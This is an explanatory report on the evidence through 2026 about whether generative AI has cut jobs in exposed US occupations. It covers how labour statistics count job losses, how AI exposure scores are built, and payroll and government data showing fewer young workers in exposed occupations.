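# Has AI cost jobs in the most exposed occupations? The evidence through 2026

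## How labour statistics record a lost job

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces text, computer code, images and other material in response to written requests. It came into wide use after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and it can do part of the work of programmers, translators, customer-service agents and office clerks. Economists have since tried to find out whether employers now need fewer of these workers. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where economists can use government surveys, employers' tax records and private payroll files, none of which was designed to measure AI's effect on jobs.

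Some of the disagreement is about what "lost job" means. It can mean that an employer dismissed someone, eliminated a post after its holder left, or did not create a post that employers once would have created. Different statistics capture each of these, and the headline unemployment rate captures the last two poorly.

### People, posts and flows

The official definitions classify people rather than jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the monthly release that reports the unemployment rate, counts everyone aged 16 or over as employed, unemployed or out of the labour force. Employed people did any paid work in the survey week, or were away from a job for a reason such as illness or holiday. Unemployed people had no work that week, were available for it, and had made a specific effort to find it in the previous four weeks. People on temporary layoff who expect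 to be called back count as unemployed even if they have not searched. Everyone else is out of the labour force, including students, retired people, and people who want a job but have stopped looking. In October 2026 the Bureau counted 7.1 million unemployed people and another 6.0 million outside the labour force who wanted a job.

The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force, which is everyone employed or unemployed. When an unemployed person stops looking for work, they leave the labour force, so the rate falls.

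A separate survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), or JOLTS, covers movement in and out of jobs. A hire is any addition to an employer's payroll during the month, and a separation is any departure from it. Separations consist of quits, which workers initiate; layoffs and discharges, which employers initiate; and other departures, which are retirements, deaths and transfers. Layoffs and discharges include firings for misconduct and the end of seasonal work as well as job cuts. A vacancy, or job opening, is a specific post that could start within 30 days and for which the employer is actively recruiting outsiders.

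Ana, an invented worker, is one of five people who write manuals for a machinery maker. In May she leaves for a newly created post as a training manager at a hospital. Her old employer finds that four writers with an AI tool can keep up with the manuals, and does not advertise her post. JOLTS would record one quit and one hire, but no layoff and no vacancy at the machinery maker. The household survey would count Ana as employed every month, and total employment would be unchanged, but the country would have one fewer technical writing job. If Ana had retired instead, total employment would have fallen by one, and she would have left the labour force without being counted as unemployed.

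Somebody may still have lost out, perhaps a 23-year-old graduate who would have had Ana's job. If he looks for work and finds none, he is counted as an unemployed new entrant, with no link to the machinery maker. If he takes a job in a café, he is counted as employed, and if he goes back to university without looking for work, he is counted as out of the labour force. In October 2026, 778,000 unemployed people were new entrants, while 3.2 million, less than half of all unemployed people, had lost a job or finished a temporary one.

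So many people start and leave jobs each month that a small change in hiring can substantially affect job growth. Employers made 5.4 million hires in October 2026 against 5.2 million separations, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026). A 2% drop in hires, with no additional dismissals or other separations, would have reduced that month's job growth by about 108,000.

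### Fewer than before, or fewer than expected

The simplest measure is an absolute fall, which means an occupation has fewer workers than it had at some earlier date. A relative shortfall is how far a group's employment is below where it would be if it had grown as fast as a comparison group's. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the best-known study in this field, reports both. It tracks American workers aged 22 to 25 from November 2022 to June 2026 and ranks occupations by exposure to AI, roughly the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Employment of this age group fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. If employment in both groups is set at 100 in November 2022, it ends near 89 in the more exposed group and 110 in the other. Since 89 is 19% below 110, the study's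 headline figure is a relative shortfall of 19%.

That 19% is a shortfall relative to the comparison group, not the share of young workers who lost a job. If employment in the exposed occupations had not changed, the same calculation would still have given a shortfall of 9%. The measure can also count one person's change of career plan twice. If a 23-year-old becomes a nursing assistant instead of a programmer, employment is lower by one in the exposed group and higher by one in the comparison group.

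An occupation can show a relative shortfall in employment without a fall in the number of jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, across all ages, employment rose by about 6% in their whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Growth that did not happen is harder to measure, because it has to be compared with a forecast or the occupation's own past trend. Suppose an occupation of 100,000 people has been growing by 3% a year and then stays flat for three years. It is then about 9,000 jobs below its trend, though nobody ever held those jobs. Whether they would have been created depends on whether the trend could have lasted. The starting date matters just as much. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington research group, found in *Class of 2026* that employment in the information sector (publishing, software, telecommunications and the like) had fallen by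 8.5% since 2023 but by only 2.0% since 2019. The sector had grown rapidly between 2019 and 2023, and most of the later loss reversed that growth.

### What each data source covers

A researcher studying young programmers needs data that report occupation and age together, cover a large number of people and are available soon after the event. Each public American source lacks at least one of these features.

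| Source | What it counts | Occupation | Age | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey (CPS) | People, through household interviews | Yes, in small samples | Yes | Monthly |
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) | Employees, through an employer survey | Yes, about 830 occupations | No | Yearly, about a year late |
| JOLTS | Vacancies, hires and separations | No | No | Monthly, about a month late |
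| Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI) | Jobs, hires and separations in employer records | No | Yes | Quarterly, about three quarters late |
| ADP payroll records | Employees of ADP's client firms | Yes, where a job title exists | Yes | Monthly |
| Online job postings | Advertisements | Yes | No | Almost at once |
| Announced layoffs | Planned job cuts | Rarely | No | On announcement |

The CPS is the source of the unemployment rate and the only source in the table that can identify people without a job. It also covers self-employed people, whom payroll data leave out. But its sample is small, at about 60,000 households in a country with some 164 million employed people, so an occupation with 100,000 workers aged 22 to 25 would appear as a few dozen respondents. Even for the whole country, the Bureau treats a monthly change in employment as statistically significant only if it exceeds about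 650,000. The series also has no data for October 2025, when the federal government shutdown prevented collection.

OEWS has far more detail on occupations and draws on about 1.1 million workplaces, but it is slow to show change. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Notes for May 2025 OEWS Estimates*, each year's figures pool six rounds of responses gathered over three years. The May 2025 estimates rest partly on responses from November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released. The Bureau updates each workplace's total employment but models the mix of occupations from the pooled responses, so a sharp change in one occupation shows up late and looks smaller than it was. OEWS also excludes the self-employed, a serious gap for translators and illustrators, many of whom freelance.

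The Census Bureau's *Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI)* come from records that employers file for unemployment insurance. They can be broken down by industry, place, firm size, and workers' age, sex and education. They also count hires and separations separately, so researchers can tell a hiring freeze from a wave of dismissals. The latest data are typically three quarters old at release, according to the Census Bureau's *National QWI (NQWI) Data*. The QWI don't record occupation, so a hospital's nurses and billing clerks all appear under health care. Equitable Growth, a research organisation in Washington, cites this as a limit on using the records to track the jobs AI affects most. A growing number of states now collect job titles in their wage records, which may eventually close the gap.

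Researchers can work around it by scoring industries instead of occupations. Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares hires of workers aged 22 to 24 across combinations of industry and state with more and less exposure to AI. It also reports that in the most exposed industries the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025 because employment had shrunk. The rate is hires divided by employment, so it can return to normal even if the lost jobs don't come back.

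ADP's payroll records carry so much weight in this debate because they hold occupation, age and monthly timing in one file. ADP runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers, but the sample in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* covers only 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month and is not representative of the economy. It contains only firms that were present in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so it omits both start-ups and firms that closed. It also over-represents larger employers, manufacturing and wholesale trade, and occupations with high exposure to AI. Job titles are missing for roughly 30% of the sample. Where they can, the researchers fill in the same worker's title from another month, and they report that this changes little. These limitations do not mean that a gap between young programmers and young nurses is false, but they are a reason to check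 its size against national data.

Online job postings provide quick, detailed data, but they measure employers' intentions. An employer can advertise a post and never fill it, or fill one by word of mouth without advertising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that generative AI can lead employers to create more postings that they have less intention of filling, so what a posting means may have changed since 2022. Private firms compile counts of announced layoffs from company statements and press reports. These counts cover planned rather than completed dismissals, and they miss every post that an employer quietly leaves empty.

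### The dates

Most studies in this field compare the periods before and after a chosen date, and the obvious dates are close together. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates steeply in March 2022, and ChatGPT was released eight months later. Higher rates tend to slow hiring, and they did so just as technology firms were coming out of a period of very fast expansion. A fall in hiring that begins in late 2022 or early 2023 therefore fits either cause.

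November 2022 is also early for AI to have had a large effect on jobs. *What is really happening to jobs*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), points out that the models of that time could do very little, and finds a direct effect more plausible from 2024, when models were more capable and more widely used. On one set of software-engineering tests, AI solved 4.4% of the problems in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. Coding agents, programs that write, run and correct code over many steps with little supervision, reached ordinary programmers in 2025; Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both appeared in the first half of that year. Coding agents cannot explain a decline that was already under way in 2023, though they could explain one that deepened later.

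### The labour market in November 2026

The American economy lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000. The unemployment rate still fell from 4.1% to 4.0%, its lowest since January 2025. Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* that the government also lowered its estimates of earlier job gains, from 60,000 to 3,000 for September and from 165,000 to 144,000 for October.

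The headline job count comes from a survey of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, while the headline unemployment rate comes from the CPS. The two can diverge because the surveys differ, but also because the labour force changes size. It shrank by 178,000 in November and by 1 million over the year, according to Rainey (2026) in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. With less immigration and more retirement, fewer new jobs are needed to keep unemployment steady. AP's *US loses 6,000 jobs but unemployment falls* (2026) cites economists who put the number needed close to zero a month.

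The gap between the forecast and the result deserves little weight because it is smaller than the Bureau's threshold for a statistically significant monthly change in the employer survey, about 122,000 jobs. The losses also do not look much like an effect of AI. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, transport and warehousing 13,000, and government 12,000, although financial firms, which employ many people in exposed occupations, also cut jobs.

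Economists read the report in opposite ways. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong", saying that nearly everyone who wants work has it. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and described a country stuck in a "low hire, low fire" situation, in which employers rarely hire or dismiss anyone.

The turnover figures support her description. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that in October the hires rate was 3.4% of employment and the rate of layoffs and discharges was 1%, near its historic low. Averaged over twelve months, the hires rate fell from 4.4% in the spring of 2022 to 3.3% in March 2026, a level EPI last finds in 2013 and 2014, during the recovery from the Great Recession. Separations also fell, largely because fewer people quit. Such a market makes it harder to find a first job, though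 people with steady jobs may barely notice it. The hires rate did not change in October even though there were 214,000 more vacancies than in September, many of them in finance and professional services, where AI might be expected to do the most harm.

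## What it means for an occupation to be exposed to AI

People expect AI to do harm in finance and professional services because many occupations there have high exposure scores. Some of these scores are based on what AI could do, and others on what people already use it for. Most studies of AI and employment begin by ranking occupations on one of these scores, so the choice of score can change which workers count as "exposed".

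### How raters score an occupation

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) introduced the exposure score that much of the later research relies on, including Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll study. The score starts from O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor, which breaks about 1,000 occupations into some 19,000 tasks. For each task, raters judged whether a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality. A task scores 1 if the model alone could do this, 0.5 if someone would first have to build extra software around the model, since that requires additional investment, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average of its task scores.

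Take an invented job, events officer at a public library, with five tasks.

| Task | Could AI halve the time? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Write the monthly newsletter | Yes, a language model alone | 1 |
| Translate leaflets into Spanish | Yes, a language model alone | 1 |
| Answer questions about bookings | Yes, with a link to the booking system | 0.5 |
| Look up past speakers in the library's files | Yes, with software that searches the files | 0.5 |
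| Set up chairs and microphones | No | 0 |

The scores add up to 3, and dividing by the 5 tasks gives an exposure of 0.6. Eloundou and colleagues also calculate a lower bound, which ignores tasks that need extra software (0.4 here), and an upper bound, which counts them in full (0.8). In some of their calculations, tasks that O\*NET labels "core" count twice as much as "supplemental" ones. If setting up chairs were the only supplemental task, the officer's exposure would rise to 0.67.

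An exposure of 0.6 does not mean that AI can do 60% of the job. If each of the officer's five tasks takes a fifth of the week, halving the time for the first two saves 20% of the week, and halving it for the first four saves 40%. The officer may still do all five tasks. Eloundou and colleagues state that their measure does not distinguish AI that helps workers from AI that displaces them.

The ratings are also less precise than their decimal scores suggest. People and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, both rated the tasks. They chose the same label only about 66% of the time, although they agreed more closely on whole occupations. The human raters knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations.

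The half-weight has a large effect on how many workers count as exposed. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) recalculated the 2023 scores with different weights for tasks that need extra software. With the usual weight of 0.5, occupations with an exposure above 0.5 employ 36.2 million Americans. That number falls to 5.5 million with a weight of 0 and rises to 74.1 million with a weight of 1. They argue that no data can settle which weight is right, because the question is how much credit to give today for software that may not exist yet.

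Some of that software now exists. The 2023 instructions described a model that could handle about 2,000 words and had no information about the past year, so summarising a longer document or looking up recent facts counted as needing extra software. Mouchel and colleagues had seven newer models rate the tasks again, this time assuming a chatbot that can browse the web and work in ordinary office programs. In the version they adjusted to match actual use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21. These shifts show that an occupation's place in the ranking can depend heavily on the method. They do not measure AI's progress since 2023, because the raters, the instructions and the evidence all changed at once.

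### Scores based on what people do with AI

A second group of measures is based on records of how people use AI. The Anthropic Economic Index, which Anthropic has published since February 2025, matches samples of Claude conversations to O\*NET tasks and sorts the conversations by how the person works with the model. In automating use, the system does the task in the worker's place, with little or no input along the way. Anthropic (2026) gives "translate this document" as an example in its June report. In complementary use, the worker still does the task but with AI's help, such as by learning from the model, developing a draft with it or asking it for feedback.

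Automating use can be hard to distinguish from complementary use. If someone asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual, Anthropic counts the conversation as automating, even though the person is still directing the work. In November 2025, 52% of conversations on the Claude.ai website were complementary and 45% were automating (Anthropic, 2026). Most use by businesses that connect their own software directly to Claude is automating.

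*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory 2026), an Anthropic report, turns these records into a score called observed exposure. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it at least 0.5 and it appears often enough in work-related Claude use (at least 100 observations). A task that counts gets a weight of 1 if the use is fully automating, 0.5 if it is complementary, and something in between if it is mixed. The occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

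Suppose Claude's records show that people mostly use it to help them write newsletters and look up past speakers, but hand over translations completely. Booking questions hardly appear, perhaps because libraries use another company's chatbot for them. Of the events officer's five tasks, newsletters and past speakers then score 0.5 each, translations score 1, and booking questions and the remaining task score 0. If the tasks take equal time, observed exposure is 0.4.

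The speaker task scores 0.5 on both measures. In the 2023 score, the half-weight means that a language model needs extra software, while in observed exposure it means that a person still does the task with AI's help. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, warn that the two weights are not interchangeable. The second weight is also an assumption, since nobody has shown that complementary use replaces half as much labour as automating use. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge such judgement calls and report that other reasonable choices leave the ranking of occupations almost unchanged.

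Because the 2023 ratings serve as a filter, observed exposure cannot independently confirm them. A task that the raters scored 0 has an observed exposure of 0 however often people use Claude for it. Such tasks make up only 3% of Claude use, so the filter discards little, but it builds in some agreement between the two measures. Mouchel and colleagues tested how well the 2023 score separates tasks with observed exposure from tasks without it. Given one task of each kind, the score ranked the one with observed exposure higher about 77% of the time. Among tasks that had passed the filter, it did so only 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The 2023 score is therefore a poor guide to which of these remaining tasks people use Claude for, though it is a fair guide to what they do not use it for.

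### Which occupations rank high, and how far the measures agree

| Score | Among the highest | At zero |
|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues, human raters | Survey researchers (84.4%), writers and authors (82.5%), interpreters and translators (82.4%) | Dishwashers, stonemasons, roofers' helpers |
| Eloundou and colleagues, GPT-4 | Mathematicians (100%), blockchain engineers (97.1%), court reporters (96.4%) | The same occupations |
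| Massenkoff and McCrory | Computer programmers (75%), customer service representatives, data entry keyers (67%) | Cooks, bartenders, lifeguards |

The bottom of the ranking is stable because the work there is physical. In 34 occupations, neither the human raters nor GPT-4 rated any task as exposed, and about 30% of American workers have an observed exposure of zero. The top is less settled. None of the five occupations that scored highest in the human ratings is among the top five in GPT-4's.

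The two kinds of measure also give very different levels of exposure. In computer and mathematical occupations, exposure is 94% by the 2023 score, while Claude use covers 33%. The gap partly reflects work people do without AI and partly work they do with other AI products.

In *AI and Coder Employment*, a Federal Reserve Board paper, Crane and Soto (2026) checked whether the same workers are most exposed on the 2023 score and in the first release of Anthropic's data on Claude use. For each measure, they took the most exposed occupations, which together employ about a fifth of the workforce. Occupations in both top groups employ 10% of workers. Another 10% of workers are in the top group only on the 2023 score, and 9% only on Claude use. The overlap is larger than the roughly 4% expected if the measures were unrelated, but about half of the workers in each top group are not in the other.

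Across 756 occupations, Mouchel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between the 2023 score and observed exposure, where 1 would be a perfect match. But more than 98% of workers in coding-intensive occupations fall in the top group on either measure, so results for software work depend less on the choice of score than results for other office jobs do.

Felten and colleagues measure exposure by linking what AI systems can do to the abilities an occupation requires, such as written comprehension, instead of rating its tasks. Eloundou and colleagues found that this score had little relation to their own once they accounted for other earlier measures. Tomlinson and colleagues base their measure on conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Crane and Soto suspect that many of these users are just looking for information, since Copilot is part of a search engine.

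Exposed workers also differ from unexposed ones in ways that have nothing to do with AI. Just before ChatGPT's release, the most exposed quarter of workers earned 47% more on average than workers with no observed exposure, and 17.4% of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed group. A study that compares these groups is also comparing well-paid office workers with cooks and mechanics, so a good or bad year in one group's industries could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

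### What one company's records leave out

Companies that sell AI supply much of this evidence. OpenAI employed three of the four researchers who built the 2023 score, and Anthropic and Microsoft hold the records behind the usage measures. These companies have commercial reasons to favor both high scores, which can advertise their products, and low scores, which can calm fears about jobs. Anthropic publishes its scores for each task and occupation, so others can redo the averages, but outsiders cannot read the conversations to check whether Anthropic matched those conversations to the right tasks.

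The users of a single product are also an unrepresentative sample. More than a third of the Claude conversations in Anthropic's first release concerned computer and mathematical occupations, which employ 3.4% of the workforce. Crane and Soto cite a study in which only 4.2% of ChatGPT prompts were about programming, though personal use may explain part of the difference. Claude's records also miss work that a lawyer does in a specialised legal product or that a call centre does with another company's model.

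Usage records also don't reliably identify the worker's job. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users in 2026 and linked their answers to their conversations. Managers were 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up 4% of sessions. When a manager asks Claude for a short program, the request counts toward the measured exposure of programmers. Respondents also said that AI could do more of their work than observed exposure implied. Anthropic says this is because the survey reached heavier users and because not everyone does every task in their occupation.

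### Why exposure does not settle whether employment rises or falls

Even a perfect exposure score wouldn't measure how much more of the work customers would buy if it became cheaper. Suppose 100 translators produce 100 units of translation a week, and AI raises each translator's output by 25%. If customers then want 10% more translation, the work requires 110 ÷ 1.25 = 88 translators, so 12 jobs are lost. If they want 40% more, it requires 140 ÷ 1.25 = 112 translators, 12 more than before. Exposure is the same in both cases. Employment stays the same only if demand grows by 25%, as much as productivity.

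When AI makes workers more productive, employment depends partly on how far prices fall and how strongly sales respond. Suppose AI lets each translator produce 25% more. If translators' pay is the only cost, wages stay the same, and firms pass on the whole saving, the price of a translation falls by 20%. If sales then grow by 10%, customers' total spending and employment both fall by 12%. If sales grow by 40%, both rise by 12%. Economists call demand elastic when a price cut raises total spending and inelastic when it lowers it. If pay is only half of the cost, the same productivity gain cuts the price by just 10%. Sales must still grow by 25% to keep employment from falling, so demand has to respond far more strongly to the price cut.

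Crane and Soto apply this reasoning to software, where cheaper code could mean fewer programmers if businesses already have most of the software they want, or more if low prices open up a much larger market. They think growth is more likely in the long run than in the short run, because firms need time to develop new products. The argument works only while each extra unit of output needs some human labour. If AI did all the work of translation, demand for translation could double without creating any work for translators.

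An average score also doesn't show how exposure is spread across the tasks in a job. Massenkoff and McCrory cite research by Hampole and colleagues in which higher average exposure reduces demand for labour, but concentration in a few tasks can offset the effect. One explanation is that workers can shift their time to tasks AI does not do. Others argue that employment may not change until AI affects every task in a job. Massenkoff and McCrory focus on the occupations with the highest average exposure and find no clear rise in unemployment there.

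### OpenAI's attempt to add demand and human necessity

In April 2026 OpenAI tried to build these missing pieces into a single classification. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) sorts 921 American occupations, with about 148 million jobs, into four groups using up to three questions. The first is whether people can use AI extensively in the occupation. If they can't, the occupation falls in the group with less immediate change (46% of jobs). If they can, the second question is whether AI would reduce the number of workers needed, after allowing for extra demand. If it wouldn't, the occupation could grow (12%). If it would, the third question is whether the work could go ahead with much less human involvement. Where it could, Richmond sees a high risk of automation (18%). Where law, personal relationships or physical work still require a person, the job will be reorganised,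 possibly with fewer workers (24%).

Richmond says these shares are not forecasts of job losses. Their weakest input is the estimate of demand, because it comes from an AI model. Richmond gave GPT-5.4 a description of each occupation and asked how much more of its output customers would buy over two to three years if the price fell by 10%. Richmond also used the model to judge where people remain necessary. Richmond calls the demand figures rough approximations and finds them largely consistent with published research. But for teachers, the model's estimates range from 0.3 to 0.45, while the study Richmond cites for comparison found 0.72.

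Richmond checks the classification against ChatGPT records, which show more use in the high-risk group than in the group with less immediate change. This is weak support because the first question already separates the two groups by how much AI could do. Contrary to what the classification would suggest, unemployment rose less in the high-risk group (0.3 percentage points between the first quarters of 2024 and 2026) than in the group with less immediate change (0.6 points), though these rates can miss young people whom employers never hired.

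Software developers do not fit neatly into any of the groups. Richmond lists them among the occupations with the most elastic demand, which points towards growth. But OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), a shorter statement on the same framework, names them as an example of a job that will reorganise. Richmond defines that group as jobs where demand is too weak to absorb the productivity gains.

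## Fewer young workers in exposed occupations

The number of young workers has fallen in more exposed occupations and grown in less exposed ones, although exposure scores can't show whether a whole occupation will shrink. The best-known evidence is the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, revised in August 2026. Researchers using government records also find that employment of young workers in exposed jobs has fallen behind, but they disagree about how much, and one large national survey shows little sign of it up to 2024.

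### What the payroll records show

The study uses a fixed set of ADP client firms with enough employees to examine young workers separately. In the November 2025 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted 250,000 to 350,000 people aged 22 to 25 in each month's sample, whereas the CPS covers only about 50,000 employed people of all ages.

The researchers rank occupations by GPT-4's ratings on the 2023 exposure score and divide them into five groups. The least exposed group includes warehouse labourers, housekeepers and plumbers. Registered nurses and lorry drivers fall in the middle, and customer-service representatives, accountants and software developers are in the most exposed group. They then count the workers in each age and exposure group every month and compare that with the count for November 2022.

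In that month, about 57 of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 were in the two most exposed groups of occupations, and 43 were in the other three. By June 2026, the 57 had fallen by about 11%, to about 51, and the 43 had grown by about 10%, to about 47. Employment in the whole age group therefore fell by only 2%. The relative shortfall has widened to 19%, from 15% in data through July 2025.

Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. This is evidence against a slump in demand for accounting or customer service, which should also reduce the employment of 40-year-olds. It doesn't rule out causes that affect only people starting out, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

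The pattern extends well beyond programmers. Leaving out all computer occupations barely changes the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, and leaving out technology firms narrows it only slightly. Under five other measures of exposure, employment of the youngest workers in the most exposed fifth also fell by 10 to 13%. About 30% of the occupations in that fifth gained young workers, compared with about 60% in the least exposed fifth.

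Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell in every region of the country, by about 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. When states are grouped by how much people use Claude relative to the size of the workforce, employment fell most, by about 19%, in the group with the highest use. One would expect this pattern if AI were responsible, but these states may differ from others in their industries and in how fast they had been hiring before 2022.

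The size of the fall depends on how researchers handle missing job titles. Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer to fill gaps from the same worker's earlier or later records, which gives a 12% fall in employment among young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Using only earlier records gives a fall of 7%, and dropping workers without a title gives 8%. All three methods show a decline, but the two alternatives make it at least a third smaller.

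The analysis uses a fixed set of firms, whose total employment grew by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 3.1% nationally. This faster growth is probably due in part to the set including only firms that survived. The gap between exposed and unexposed young workers is similar when firms can enter and leave the sample. The payroll records are confidential, so outsiders cannot rerun the analysis, but the researchers publish results by occupation.

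### Why the headline figure changed

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have published headline figures of 13%, 16% and 19%. Only the first two were adjusted for what was happening at each firm, so the three do not form a trend. Without that adjustment, the shortfall rose from 15% to 19%.

The adjustment is needed because firms with many exposed workers may cut jobs for reasons unrelated to exposure. Suppose a software company employs 80 young people in exposed jobs and 20 in other jobs, while a hotel chain employs 20 in exposed jobs and 80 in others. The software company loses a big customer and halves its staff in both kinds of job, while the hotel chain's staffing stays the same. Across the two firms, exposed employment falls from 100 to 60, and other employment falls from 100 to 90. The simple measure shows exposed employment a third lower than other employment, although neither firm treated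 exposed jobs differently. An estimate that compares exposed and unexposed workers within the same firm and month would show no gap.

The adjustment can also hide a real effect. If AI leads the software company to hire fewer people of every kind, the firm-adjusted estimate attributes the whole cut to conditions at the company instead of AI. The estimate also depends on firms that employ young people in occupations across the range of AI exposure, and these firms tend to be large.

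This estimate has become less stable. In the August 2025 version, young employment in the most exposed fifth had fallen by 11.7 log points relative to the least exposed fifth. (For small changes, a log point is close to 1%.) With the same rules for choosing firms, the current data show a fall of 5.3 log points, which is not statistically significant. The fall for the second most exposed fifth grew from 10.5 to 12.8 log points. Looser rules that admit more firms give falls of 6.8 and 11.3 log points for the two groups, both statistically significant.

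The new version covers more months, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the change in the estimate mainly to how they process the data. They improved the matching of ADP's job codes to exposure scores and began filling in missing titles. Such a large change makes the estimate a weak basis for a headline and is a good reason to prefer the simple measure, although that measure cannot separate problems at particular firms from problems in particular occupations. In the most exposed fifth, only 5 to 7 log points of a raw gap of about 20 remain after the adjustment. The two figures come from different sets of firms, but the comparison suggests that much of the raw gap arises between firms rather than within them.

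In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge that this "raises legitimate questions" about AI's role in the gap and about how far the results apply outside the sample.

### Hiring and departures

The number of workers aged 22 to 25 can fall quickly even if employers dismiss no one. If an employer has 40 such workers, ten of each age, then ten turn 26 and leave the age group each year, even if they keep their jobs. The group stays at 40 if the employer hires ten 22-year-olds a year, but falls to 28 within four years if it hires only seven a year.

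The payroll records point to a decline through reduced hiring rather than dismissals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker appears on a firm's payroll who was not there the month before, and a separation when a worker disappears from it. They add up each over twelve months and divide by the group's size a year earlier. Both rates have fallen since 2022 at all ages and levels of exposure. Among young workers, hiring fell more in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed, while separations fell at least as much. A wave of dismissals would have had the opposite effect on separations.

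A general hiring slowdown could produce some of this difference by itself. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later and depend on employers hiring then. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they see a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, and among workers aged 18 to 21.

The payroll data show that departures do not explain the gap, but they can't show that dismissals stayed the same, because they don't record why someone left. Quits have fallen across the country, so total separations could drop even if employers were dismissing somewhat more people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Hyman and colleagues that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among exposed college-educated workers in California.

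Tucker's *You're (not) Hired*, which uses government records from the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI), also attributes the fall in young workers' employment mainly to reduced hiring. In the most exposed fifth of industry and state combinations, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it remained stable in less exposed industries. Hiring of this age group in the most exposed fifth dropped immediately after the release and stayed lower. Tucker finds the association between exposure and fewer young hires in most sectors of the economy, not only in the few that contain most of the highly exposed industries.

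Hiring of young workers to replace those who left also dropped abruptly, compared with that of older workers in the same industries. Similarly, Ana's old employer did not advertise her post after she left. The QWI can show this drop by industry, but not whether AI caused it.

Such an immediate drop is hard to explain by AI alone, because the models of late 2022 could do so little. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where the payroll researchers work, reports that with the broadest set of controls, the decline in exposed occupations becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and it attributes the earlier declines mostly to other factors.

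Meng and Chen show that the split between hiring and separations also depends on how one counts very short jobs. Suppose a firm hires ten people in a quarter, four of them leave before the quarter ends, and five existing workers leave as well. Counting everyone gives ten hires and nine separations. Leaving out the four who joined and left within the quarter gives six hires and five separations. The firm has gained one worker on either count.

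They use both counts to compare young workers in exposed industries with young workers in other industries and with workers aged 35 to 44. On either count, hires and separations together lower the young workers' relative employment by about 24 log points. When every short job is included, hires contribute 5 points of the fall (about a fifth) and separations 19, though the 5-point estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. When jobs that start and end within the quarter are left out, hires contribute 15 points (more than three-fifths) and separations 9.

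This does not directly contradict the payroll result, since Meng and Chen compare industries and subtract what happened to older workers. A job that lasts six weeks does little to establish someone in an occupation, so the count that leaves out such jobs is arguably the better guide to lasting entry. Even on that count, separations contribute to the decline, so the evidence suggests that it comes mostly, but not entirely, from reduced hiring.

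### Where people hand the task to AI

If AI is replacing young workers, their employment should fall most in occupations where people use it to do tasks in the worker's place. Brynjolfsson and colleagues test this with the Anthropic Economic Index. For each age group, they relate the change in an occupation's employment to automating use, complementary use and total use of Claude, considered together. They express each measure in standard deviations, so an occupation one standard deviation above average has clearly more of that kind of use than most.

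| Age | Most exposed fifth compared with least exposed | One standard deviation more automating use | One standard deviation more complementary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9% | −9.8% | +1.6% |
| 26–30 | −4.8% | −3.6% | +1.0% |
| 31–34 | −1.4% | −1.7% | +1.4% |
| 35–40 | +0.1% | −1.4% | +0.4% |
| 41–49 | +3.1% | −0.8% | +2.4% |
| 50 and over | −0.9% | −0.6% | +1.5% |

The first column of figures compares exposure groups regardless of type of use. The other two hold the remaining kinds of use constant. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment grew about 10 percentage points less between November 2022 and June 2026 in occupations with one standard deviation more automating use. This association weakens steadily with age and is indistinguishable from zero beyond 30. Complementary use has no clear association with employment among young workers, but a small positive one among those aged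 41 to 49.

These results use Claude conversations from the index's March 2025 release, which covers only the consumer product. They also hold with later releases that include businesses' own software connected to Claude, which give a figure of −8.4% for the youngest workers.

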